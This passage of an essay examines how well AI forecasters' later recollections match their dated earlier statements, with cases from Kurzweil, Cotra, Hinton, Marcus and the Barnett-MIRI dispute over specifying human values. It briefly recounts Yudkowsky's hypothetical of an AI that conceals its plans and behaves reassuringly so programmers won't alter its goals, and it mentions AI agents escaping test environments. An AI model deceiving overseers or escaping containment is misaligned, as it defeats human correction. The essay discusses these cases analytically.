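It is also hard to say whether 42% is a good score. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance, but nobody knows what chance would be for predictions this varied. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, a follow-up whose graders agreed with one another only moderately, Armstrong (2020) suspected that most people in 1999 would have done a lot worse. One commenter on the earlier results had marked which of the book's predictions seemed right as a high school student, and offered to check whether the copy was still at home. Those marks could have provided a small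 comparison.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded that Kurzweil's predictions were surprisingly good but that his own assessment of them was very inaccurate. They thought the inaccurate self-assessment cast some doubt on his later predictions.

### A score is not a memory

Kurzweil's retrospective score of 86% for his own predictions is almost no evidence about his memory, because he had the book and quoted from it. He and the volunteers mostly disagreed about whether its predictions matched the world of 2009.

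In two places, though, Kurzweil's essay can be compared with the book's wording. In one, he quotes the prediction about computers in "clothing and jewelry" as if the sentence ended there, but the book goes on to give wristwatches, rings, earrings and other body ornaments as examples. Without those examples, a phone in a shirt pocket seems to fit the prediction much better. Kurzweil was responding to a critic, who may have been the one to shorten the sentence.

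The other case concerns phones that translate speech. In the essay's overview, Kurzweil says the dispute is about whether such technology existed by 2009, and points to apps released that year. Rennie says the prediction was that people would commonly use it. Kurzweil may have remembered this stronger version, since he had conceded to the blogger that one could quibble about "common".

The essay is an imperfect dated record. Its cover is dated October 2010, but the text mentions a Samsung announcement from that December, so somebody revised it later.

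### Forecasts with questions written by someone else

Forecasters have much less room to grade themselves generously when other people write the questions and decide the answers. On 13 December 2024, Ajeya Cotra answered eleven questions about AI in 2025 in a survey run by a group called Sage. Five were about benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), four about the risk categories OpenAI uses for its models, and two about AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI. A year later, Sage filled in the results, and Cotra scored herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

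She had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had forecast that leading AI companies would be earning about $17 billion a year by December 2025, and Sage's figure was about $30.5 billion. Both numbers were on record, so there was no vague wording for her to reinterpret.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was the exception among the benchmarks. About a week after she submitted her forecasts, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from about 2% to about 24%. Without a record of those forecasts, she might easily have come to remember expecting such a jump.

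Even with fixed questions, some arguments remain. Sage had given her a starting figure of about $4.5 billion for 2024, but a friend later told her the true figure was nearer $6.4 billion. Her forecast implied growth of about 3.8 times. Starting from the higher figure, the same growth would have given about $24 billion, which is closer but still too low.

The survey also recorded her number but not her reasoning. Cotra first thought she had missed because she misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue instead of December's revenue multiplied by twelve. That explanation would have been flattering, because the whole year's revenue came very close to her forecast of $17 billion. She then decided that she "must have" multiplied Sage's starting figure by a growth rate, in which case the misreading hadn't mattered. After only a year, she was inferring how she had made the forecast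 rather than remembering it.

Cotra felt that in previous years she had made the opposite errors: she had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated AI's practical usefulness. But she said it was hard to be sure, because she hadn't registered clear predictions.

Her forecasts for 2026 leave slightly more room for judgement. They cover tasks such as organising a child's birthday party. Where a proper test would cost too much, she plans to rely on friends who know what current AI can do.

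### Choosing which predictions to examine

Sage's survey also required Cotra to report on all eleven forecasts, whereas a critic of someone else's record can pick the worst ones. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, did this openly in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), where he argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk special weight. He labeled his evidence "some cherry-picked examples" in a heading and warned that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky.

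Garfinkel gives six examples and considers two fairly clear. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty, he guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The other examples depend more on Garfinkel's judgement. In one of them, a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power making a sudden breakthrough in a basement.

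Suppose one forecaster got 20 of 200 predictions wrong and another got 100 of 200 wrong. A critic looking for six bad errors can find them in either record, so the list barely helps readers tell the two forecasters apart. If the critic instead drew six predictions at random, getting six wrong ones would be about 30,000 times more likely with the second forecaster than with the first.

Selected examples can still refute a claim that somebody has never been badly wrong. Garfinkel's stated aim was close to this. He argued that Yudkowsky's record was "at least pretty mixed". He thinks cherry-picking is normally a bad idea but defends it here because Yudkowsky's readers already respected him highly and Yudkowsky often mentioned his own successes. That is a fair reason to publish the failures, but selected successes and failures can't be combined into an accuracy rate. Kurzweil also complained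 that his critics used selective examples. One of them had listed three of his accurate predictions and five supposedly false ones.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that most people have no such list of errors because they never made any big claims. He thought that a mixed record comes with working on new questions, and that Garfinkel's method favors people who are quiet or who mostly repeat the consensus. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having unusually reliable probabilities.

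The critics' own records were not examined in the same way. Garfinkel says in a footnote that he is making no claim about how his own record compares. He does mention one bad call by Hanson, who had praised Cyc, a long-running attempt to write out common-sense knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end. But a comparison would require applying the same search rule to Yudkowsky, Hanson, Ngo and Garfinkel, and reporting how many checkable predictions each had made and how many had failed.

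Garfinkel's last example is closer to the subject of memory. He says that, as far as he knows, Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these failures into account. One critic objected that Yudkowsky had disowned his pre-2002 views dozens of times. Garfinkel replied that he had mentioned this in the post, and that the disavowals he knew of were about neglecting alignment, not about overconfident forecasting. Searching Yudkowsky's posts could settle much of this if both sides first agreed on what counts as an acknowledgement.

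Graders can avoid selection bias more easily when they try to collect every prediction. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) reports that the research group Arb searched 475 files of non-fiction by three famous science fiction writers, about a third of what they had published, and scored every prediction it could find. Arb wasn't asked to record how confident the writers had been, so its results can't show whether the writers knew which of their predictions were less reliable.

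### Language models as graders

Collecting every prediction takes a long time, and several people have tried using language models to do it. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) compares how a person and a model graded the scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The human grader listed the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and scored each one with Arb's system, which gives 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty.

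| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The published table gives the last two totals as 8 and 6, which is an addition error. The error may be left over from an earlier count, because the grader first recorded 33 predictions and the model then found two more.

The results give reasonable support to the AI Futures Project's statement that the scenario has "held up well", especially since Kokotajlo presented it as one possible future, not a list of forecasts. But the grader spent only about an hour on the scores and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several after hearing from Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, though Lifland didn't review them all carefully.

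A script divided the scenario into passages of up to about 750 words and asked the model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to extract predictions, then asked again for any it had missed. The model produced 29 predictions, and the grader accepted 23. The model merged some predictions, missed others, and turned a sentence about China's plans for Taiwan in 2024 into a prediction about 2030, which it then graded as though 2030 had already happened.

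The model's knowledge ended in October 2023 and it could not search the web, so the grader compared its scores with his own only for 2022 and 2023. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.75 points on the two-point scale. Judging by the human scores for those years, giving every prediction 1 point would have produced an average difference of about 0.74, and marking every prediction correct would have produced one of only 0.47. On this evidence, the model was useful for finding predictions but not for grading them. Current models are far stronger and can search the web, so they would probably do much better.

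In the summer of 2026 Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI until 2015, used newer Claude models to assess four early AI safety texts: a paper Yudkowsky drafted in 2006, Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives that AI systems might develop, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation in which Muehlhauser himself took part. He asked roughly how accurate or prescient each document seemed and which of its claims were most clearly false or badly calibrated. He then had Claude check its own findings and correct any problems.

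According to Muehlhauser's summary, Claude judged that Yudkowsky's paper and Bostrom's book were mostly right about the nature of the problem but mostly wrong about the kind of technology involved. Claude also found that some of Omohundro's drives had appeared, though in systems unlike those he expected. It rated Yudkowsky as both the most wrong and the most prescient participant in the 2013 conversation.

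Muehlhauser published the prompts in outline and said that he hadn't checked the assessments. Since he asked for an overall impression and the clearest errors, there was no fixed list of claims, and another run might have picked different claims. Claude was presumably trained on years of commentary about these famous texts, so its verdict may partly repeat that commentary. The assessments would be most useful for finding passages that a person should read.

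A much larger audit covers Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract and score 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022. The scores reflect the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, more were right than wrong, and his specific, technical claims did best. For example, the models scored 57% of 120 claims about AI systems making things up as supported, but 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted by events.

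No human verified the verdicts. Claude scored the claims from its own judgement and saved no reasons or sources. ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared the themes with AI companies' documentation, which is an unlikely source of confirmation that the companies' products are faulty. When readers complained, Goldblatt agreed that nobody could audit the individual verdicts and compared the dataset to a structured first draft.

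Armstrong's problems recur at this scale. One trivial claim marked "supported" is that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Marcus also repeats himself, and if he makes the same correct point in thirty posts, it can count thirty times. Removing duplicates and trivial claims might substantially raise or lower the overall percentage.

### From grading predictions to testing memory

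Marcus also graded his own seven predictions for 2024 and said that all of them had come true. In 2025 he asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique, and Habryka gave him 3.25 out of 7. They disagreed most sharply about the prediction "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". Habryka marked it false because 2024 brought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Marcus thought the test he had set was the absence of GPT-5, and he called the assessment uncharitable. He said he would respond in more detail to a balanced study of his predictions going back to 1998.

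Marcus and Habryka then disagreed about when people had expected GPT-5. Marcus recalled that practically everybody had thought it was imminent, while Habryka doubted that anyone in late 2023 had expected it within a few months. Another reader looked up old prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In the last months of 2023, they gave a 2–7% chance that GPT-5 would appear that year, but in January 2024 one gave a 76% chance that it would appear before 2025. Both accounts fit the markets if by "imminent" Marcus meant within a year rather than within a few months.

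The reader could check these two memories because both men had described a past belief and a dated record of it existed. The grading exercises use dated records of predictions, but they usually don't include the forecaster's own recollection of them. To test Kurzweil's memory, somebody would have had to ask him, before he reopened the book, what he had predicted for 2009 and how confidently.

Armstrong's 172 statements would be well suited to testing how accurately forecasters remember their own words. A tester could mix some of the original statements with altered ones, changing "some" to "most" or 2009 to 2015, and ask the forecaster which were genuine. If forecasters tended to choose the versions that turned out to be right, that would show hindsight bias. The Marcus dataset could supply thousands of dated claims for a similar test, once a person had checked that the models extracted them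 correctly.

Language models could find the passages that bear on a remembered belief, but they may read later events into them. Grading a prediction requires knowing how it turned out, which makes it harder to judge what the text meant when it was written. A model trained on reports of AI agents breaking out of their test environments may see a clearer warning of this in a 2006 paper than a reader would have seen at the time. Using a model trained before the event would help with recent texts. Otherwise, the model should at least quote the exact words behind each verdict, so that a person can check whether they are as specific as the verdict implies.

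An experimenter could measure the size of this bias using old forecasts about events too obscure for the model to have learned the outcomes. The experimenter would tell the model in one conversation that the event happened and in another that it didn't, and each time ask how confident the forecaster had sounded. Any difference in the answers would come from the stated outcome, apart from random variation between runs. The same model can do both readings because nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. Testing people this way would take two groups, since they can't forget the first outcome they were told.

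## Interviews and essays recalling earlier views of neural networks

Well-known AI researchers often describe their old views in interviews, speaking from memory and rarely with a list of past forecasts like Lifland's. Geoffrey Hinton has done this more than most. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his decades of work on *neural networks*, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Since 2023 he has told interviewers that he was wrong about how soon AI would overtake people and about what it would do to radiologists.

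### Hinton on when AI would overtake people

In 2023 Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". The quotation appears in *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, an online discussion of the interview.

*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), The New Yorker's profile of Nick Bostrom, includes an earlier statement for comparison. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London, the magazine's reporter heard Hinton tell Bostrom that he didn't expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070."

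Hinton's account matches what he said in 2015, although "or even longer" allows for any later date. He gave 2070, then 55 years away, as the earliest date, not the most likely one. Thirty to fifty years from 2015 would have been 2045 to 2065. But he didn't say which year he was remembering, and if it was 2020, the range would reach 2070.

If he misremembered his old forecast, he remembered it as earlier than it was, which would understate how much his view had changed. But one remark at the end of a conference is weak evidence. He may have been speaking for effect, since he went straight on to say that he was "in the camp that is hopeless".

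Hinton also said in 2023 that when people used to ask him how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The New Yorker's reporter witnessed one such exchange. Bostrom asked Hinton why he did the research if he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter recognised an echo of Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet". Hinton's account therefore also matches the record for at least one occasion.

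On a later podcast from The New Yorker, Hinton called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". This is harder to reconcile with his answer in 2015, when the reporter asked him whether people could control AI. He said that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, which is close to the warning he is now known for.

Hinton may have meant that he was late compared with Bostrom, who wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s. Or he may have seen the argument in 2015 without worrying much about something he didn't expect before 2070. "Partial match" seems the fairest verdict. By calling himself a latecomer, he gives up some credit for foresight but avoids having to explain why he continued his research for years after seeing the problem.

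### What Hinton said about radiologists

Hinton's most famous forecast is about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He made it in Toronto at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference, which AuntMinnie's *AI will bring doctors and machines together in radiology* dates to October 2016. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. Data Skeptic's *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?* quotes him as continuing, "People should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that *deep learning* (the use of neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists in five years, though "it might be ten years".

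Writers quote the remark differently. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, also quotes it as "People should stop". Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, quotes it as "I think we should stop", and AuntMinnie as "we should stop". The "I think" matters a little because it makes the advice sound less certain. Gans's wording is probably more reliable, since he posted the video beside it.

The ten-year hedge has been reported less accurately. Wachter has an ellipsis where Data Skeptic has the words about ten years. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, a study that tested AI on part of a British radiology exam, omits the hedge and then says that the five years have passed. Gary Marcus also quotes only the five years in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), published less than five and a half years after the conference. Quiroz-Gutierrez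 (2026) includes the ten years but presents them as an upper limit ("10 at most").

The advice was bad in all of these versions. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to figures Gans quotes, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high.

### Whether he meant only image analysis

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said that he hadn't made clear he was "speaking purely about image analysis", and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The quoted words are the reporter's paraphrase of an email from Hinton.

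Gans suggests separating Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction, that deep learning would do better than radiologists, fits the narrower meaning well. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton's reason was that the software would have more experience. A program can get that experience by looking at millions of scans, but looking at scans doesn't teach it to discuss treatment with a patient.

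The advice to stop training radiologists could follow even from the narrower meaning, though losing one task seems too little reason to close a profession's training programmes. If interpreting scans takes a third of radiologists' time, which is roughly Gans's figure for diagnosis, and AI takes over all of it, hospitals will need a third fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. If careers last about thirty years, roughly a third of radiologists will retire within ten, so a ten-year halt in training would leave about the right number. Hinton also said, in Wachter's longer quotation, that "we've got plenty of radiologists already".

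Hinton gave a different explanation in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. One of his former students had a medical degree, didn't much like people, and took a job where he only interpreted scans. Hinton said this student had been his model of a radiologist. If so, he had no reason in 2016 to distinguish a claim about image analysis from a claim about radiologists, because he thought image analysis was the job. This explains the advice more simply than the calculation about retirements. But it is a memory from ten years later, and no document from 2016 seems to support it.

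Better evidence comes from 27 March 2017, when IDWick (2017), in *Interesting New Yorker article about Deep-Learning, Medicine and Radiology*, copied long passages from a new magazine article onto a forum for radiologists. Another user added a passage in which Hinton said that radiologists would move from perceptual work, which a well-trained pigeon could probably do, to "far more cognitive things". So within about five months of the conference, Hinton was distinguishing reading scans from the rest of a radiologist's job.

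Hinton's 2025 account therefore partly matches the record. He gave a version of the narrower meaning in the 2017 interview, when the five years had barely begun, so he didn't invent it after his forecast failed. But what he said on stage was broader, as he admits, and the interview doesn't establish what he had in mind the previous October, since he may have become more careful after radiologists objected.

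His critics, by contrast, have exaggerated the claim. AuntMinnie reported in 2025 that he had predicted that within five years AI would do everything radiologists can do. None of the published quotations goes that far.

### A hospital or a conference

In the June 2026 interview, Hinton said he hadn't thought of his prediction as a public statement: "It was just a lecture at a hospital." A critic could easily call this a false memory, because a video shows Hinton making the famous remark on a conference stage next to the AI researchers Rich Sutton, who nods, and Yoshua Bengio.

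But the article that IDWick copied in 2017 quotes Hinton making the same forecast and adding, "I said this at a hospital. It did not go down too well." He had probably made the forecast at least twice, and by 2026 he either remembered only the hospital or had merged the two occasions. It would be natural for him to remember the hospital better, because people there objected, while Gans recalls no pushback at the conference.

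The account partly matches the record, and its error favors Hinton because a lecture to hospital staff sounds less like a public forecast. A checker who knew only about the video would have judged him too harshly.

Hinton made another error in the same interview, which made his own prediction look worse than it was. He said he had predicted that "in about 5 years radiologists wouldn't be reading scans anymore". In 2016 he had said that AI would do better than radiologists, not that they would stop reading scans, and he had allowed that it might take ten years. AI could outperform radiologists for years before hospitals handed the work over. Gans attributes some of the delay to regulators, who require a new approval when a company retrains a model, and to insurers, who are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis.

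The missing hedge also affects what Hinton expects now. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said in a talk that he had underestimated the time needed by a factor of about three. Tripling five years gives a date of 2031, while tripling ten would give 2046.

### Marcus on his 2022 article

Marcus has been recalling his old views to show that he was right. In his Fortune essay *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) looks back at the Nautilus article and argues against the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that companies could reach AGI by training ever larger models on more data. He says he "first aired" his concern in March 2022. Nautilus published the article on 10 March 2022, so he has the date right.

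He is less accurate about how sure he was. In 2025 he writes that he "always knew" the improvement from scaling "couldn't last forever". A few lines later he reproduces two paragraphs that he calls central to the 2022 article, and one describes the scaling laws as "mere observations that might not hold forever", which is less certain. In his defence, the 2022 title said that deep learning *was* hitting a wall, which is bolder than either sentence. His account is best judged a partial match, because it leaves out the uncertainty he expressed in 2022.

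By February 2025 Marcus believed that pure scaling had failed, so hindsight bias could have affected his memory whether or not he was right. AI has improved enormously since he wrote the essay, but that is a matter for outcome grading. (The machine-graded audit of his claims starts too late to include the Nautilus article.)

Marcus also writes that "almost the entire elite of deep learning" fought back against the article. He names Altman, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, and quotes Altman and LeCun. LeCun is plainly referring to the article, because he mocks the phrase "hitting a wall". Altman, as Marcus quotes him, asks for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic" and names nobody. These are good examples of hostility from famous people, but four people are too few to show what almost all of the field's leaders thought.

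Marcus made a stronger claim in an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. When the interviewer mentioned that language models might be reaching "diminishing returns", he replied that he had coined the phrase in his 2022 essay. Economists used it long before then, so he presumably meant that he was the first to apply it to deep learning, but even this looks doubtful. According to a reader's note in an annotated copy of his 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, the paper quotes another AI researcher, François Chollet, on "diminishing returns". If the note is right, Marcus published Chollet's use of the phrase four years before his own essay.

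He might still have been the first to apply it to scaling up language models. To test that, a checker would have to search everything people wrote about the subject between 2020, when OpenAI published its scaling laws paper, and March 2022.

### When narrowing a claim is fair

Hinton's radiology forecast is one of several that the forecasters themselves later narrowed. The New Yorker's 2015 profile includes another, by Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT. In October 2014, Poggio said describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest things for a machine to do, and predicted it would take at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top".

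When the reporter asked about this, Poggio dismissed the captions as automatic associations and said that the system didn't understand what it saw. He may have meant understanding all along, since he had called the task "intellectually challenging". But in the quoted remarks from October he spoke only of describing an image, which Google's system did. He acknowledged that human intelligence might be the same kind of association, in which case he had been wrong, and asked, "How do you decide?"

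One way to decide is to check whether the person expressed the narrower meaning before the forecast began to look wrong. Hinton passes this test because he described the remaining work of radiologists in early 2017. Poggio had only a month to explain himself, so a checker would need to read what he wrote about image description before October 2014. If he had already argued that captions without understanding wouldn't count, his defence would be much stronger.

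Gans found Hinton's argument compelling in 2016, and years later he worried that he and his co-authors might have simply repeated it in their book *Prediction Machines*. The book lists five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term, and leaves open whether radiologists would fill them. Gans wrote "Phew" and said he could now gloat. His account matches the book, which he checked before writing about it.

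### Which way the errors point

The comparisons come out as follows:

| Later account | Earlier statement | Verdict | Whom any error favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023: AI had seemed 30 to 50 years away, or more | 2015: not before 2070 | match | nobody |
| Hinton, 2023: he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer | 2015: discovery is "too sweet" | match | nobody |
| Hinton, on a podcast: a latecomer to worrying about risks | 2015: doubted that people could control AI | partial match | unclear |
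| Hinton, 2025: he meant only image analysis | 2016: stop training radiologists | partial match | Hinton |
| Hinton, 2026: it was just a lecture at a hospital | 2016: a conference stage; 2017: mentions a hospital | partial match | Hinton |
| Hinton, 2026: no more reading scans in about five years | 2016: AI better in five years, perhaps ten | partial match | his critics |
| Marcus, 2025: always knew that scaling couldn't last | 2022: scaling laws might not hold | partial match | Marcus |
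| Marcus, in an interview: coined "diminishing returns" | 2018: apparently quoted Chollet using it | probable mismatch | Marcus |
| Gans: his book didn't just repeat Hinton | 2018: the book lists five roles for people | match | nobody |

Four of the errors favour the speaker and one goes against him. Psychologists would expect this of people with reputations to protect, but the evidence is weak because six of the nine rows come from one man, and three of those six concern the same forecast.

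Famous cases aren't a representative sample. People look up Hinton's remark about radiologists because it was striking and turned out badly. Researchers who said something cautious in 2016 and remember it correctly rarely get written about. Journalists have also been quoting Hinton's remark to him for ten years, which may have kept his memory fresh, or he may now be remembering the quotations.

What counts as an error in someone's favour is also debatable. Hinton's admission that he once thought AI was decades away makes his present warnings more persuasive because it shows that he changed his mind, even though admitting to a bad forecast seems damaging. Exaggerating his earlier scepticism would also have helped him. To count favourable errors properly, a researcher would have to decide in advance what each speaker stood to gain.

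A fairer test could start from a list of people drawn up before anyone knew whose forecasts would fail. Ford (2018) provides one in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of long conversations with some of the most prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs of the time. A checker could ask all of them what they had told Ford, before they reread it, and compare their answers with the book. Ford says his choice of people was subjective, but he can't have based it on how well they would remember the conversation.

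## The dispute over what MIRI said about teaching AI human values

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is easy to check because it was a few sentences long and is on video. It is much harder to check what a group of people used to consider difficult, especially when the evidence is spread over many years of essays, talks and papers. In October 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that writers at MIRI had misjudged part of the alignment problem. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person could. Barnett believed that MIRI had treated getting a computer to make such judgments as an important unsolved problem. He concluded that its researchers should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they used to.

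Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger replied below the post that Barnett had misunderstood their past views. Soares was running MIRI when he gave one of the disputed talks, and Bensinger had worked with both men for ten years. Everyone involved relied partly on memory, including Barnett, who wrote that he "distinctly" recalled MIRI people making a big deal of the problem.

### The outcome pump

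Much of the argument concerns Yudkowsky's short 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It describes an imaginary device, the outcome pump, that contains a tiny time machine. The user gives each possible future a chance of being reset, and the pump keeps resetting time until it reaches a future that survives. Futures with a low chance of reset therefore become much more likely. For example, if the user tells the pump to reset whenever a coin lands tails, the coin will land heads.

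The user in the story is in a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so he selects her body from a photograph and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which satisfies his instructions because it moves her far from the centre. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

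The user could keep adding exceptions to his wish forever. He wants his mother alive, unburned, not traumatised and still in touch with her family, and he would accept the death of the family dog to save her but would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He describes the size of that morality by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that could reproduce all the judgements a person would make. He writes that this length is finite, but that doesn't make it small. The only safe genie is one that shares all of the user's criteria, and such a genie wouldn't need to hear a wish.

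Later writers gave this kind of difficulty several names. "Value specification" is the problem of stating what humans value in a form that an AI system could be directed to pursue. Arbital, an online reference work on alignment that Yudkowsky helped write, has an entry for "value identification", the problem of identifying for an advanced AI which outcomes are valuable and which are not. Barnett uses the two terms interchangeably.

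### Barnett's argument

Barnett's argument depends on separating three claims that people often run together:

- **Understanding:** an AI will not know what humans value.
- **Specification:** it is hard to state what humans value in a form that a developer can use.
- **Caring:** it is hard to make an AI pursue those values, even with a good statement of them.

Barnett says repeatedly that he does not attribute the understanding claim to MIRI, though he thinks MIRI's writers made the other two. He was objecting to a defence he had heard in conversations about GPT-4. According to that defence, MIRI had only ever thought it would be difficult to make an AI care about human values, so a model that merely understands people shouldn't change anyone's mind.

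Specifying human values requires more than an AI that understands them, because the AI might lie about them or stay silent. A developer needs something that can take a description of an outcome and reliably judge how good it is. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to this because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant rather than what they literally said. He expected developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a later model, ask how good it was, and use the answer as a "human value function".

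He claimed that one part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI had portrayed it, not that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was now easy. In a footnote, he guessed that this part had looked so hard because MIRI's writers expected AI to understand language only just before it reached AGI, too late for anyone to use that ability in alignment work.

### What MIRI wrote about understanding and caring

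What MIRI wrote at the time supports its account of what it said about whether AI would understand human values. In its technical research agenda, MIRI wrote that it isn't enough to build systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals". It compared such systems to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. Both sides quote the 2017 version, and Bensinger found the same point in the agenda MIRI published in 2014. Soares also warned, in the abstract of his paper on value learning, that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions might not act on them.

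In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky told a story about an AI built to produce smiles. It asks its programmers, in English, whether it may inject people with heroin, and they forbid it to administer drugs. As it gets smarter, it works out how to make people's brains produce their own opiates. It also understands people well enough to realise that the programmers wouldn't want this and would change its goals if they found out, so it behaves reassuringly.

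These passages also show that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, MIRI already considered it a problem to get an AI to pursue human values and not just know them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger therefore didn't invent this distinction to explain away the success of language models. On this point, all three pass the test that seemed fair for Hinton and Poggio, which was whether a person had stated the narrower meaning before events made it convenient.

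### What MIRI wrote about specification

Barnett's best evidence comes from Arbital. Its account of the complexity of value attributes the difficulty of building an AI that does the right thing to the fact that "niceness requires a lot of work to specify", and explicitly rejects the explanation that AIs naturally have desires opposed to niceness. Another entry, which Barnett quotes and believes Yudkowsky wrote, describes "the central problem of value identification in superintelligence". Ideally, according to the entry, a function would take a complete physical description of the universe and return what people truly value. Such a function would "probably" solve "the whole problem", but as of 2017 every formal proposal for something that could learn to produce those values had quickly failed.

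Arbital plainly describes specification as hard and important. But the function it describes is more demanding than the one GPT-4 provides, because it has to read the state of every particle and return human value "in all its glory". GPT-4 reads a paragraph and answers about as well as a thoughtful stranger would. Whether GPT-4 represents progress on the Arbital problem depends on how much of the problem lies in the gap between these two functions.

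Soares's 2017 talk, available on the EA Forum as *intro to caring about ai alignment as an ea cause*, is the clearest case of someone at MIRI treating specification and caring as separate tasks. Soares uses the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He calls this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he mentions is that Mickey's instructions left out many other things Mickey cares about. Later he draws an arrow to each of the two tasks where he says the critical work mostly lies: designing a good process for learning values, and making sure that the part of the system that chooses actions is correctly connected to the result.

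Bensinger objected to another of Barnett's quotations from the talk, in which Soares says the serious question is how to ensure that "the objectives we've specified are correct". Bensinger pointed out that this sentence introduces a quotation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about what goes into an AI's goals, not what the AI believes. He is right, but Russell's first point there is that human values are "very difficult to pin down". Bensinger's objection therefore refutes the understanding claim, which Barnett wasn't making, but not the specification claim.

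He had a better answer to Barnett's use of Soares's paper. Barnett quoted Soares as saying that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In the sentences that follow, Soares worries about finding the right part of an AI's internal model of a person and keeping track of it as the model changes. The AI might first represent the person as a simple set of rewards, later as a collection of cells, and eventually as quantum fields. Earlier in the paper, Soares gives the example of an AI trained to make diamonds by being taught to recognise carbon atoms. If it then learns nuclear physics and starts describing the world in protons and neutrons, it may no longer find anything in its model that counts as carbon.

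A developer can ask GPT-4 a moral question without locating anything inside it. One could argue that this makes solving Soares's problem unnecessary, or that the problem remains because a developer would still need to connect the right internal concept to the AI's goals. The quotation doesn't show which view Soares would have taken in 2016.

The research agenda doesn't fully support either side, and both quoted the same part of it. MIRI wrote that setting down the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. That supports Barnett on specification. But in the next paragraph, MIRI wrote that AI systems could learn values from examples, much as they learn to recognise cats in pictures. Nobody wrote GPT-4's moral judgements by hand, so in this respect it succeeded by roughly the method MIRI recommended trying. Its success is evidence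 against MIRI only if MIRI expected the learning to be much harder than it was, and MIRI didn't say in the agenda how hard it would be.

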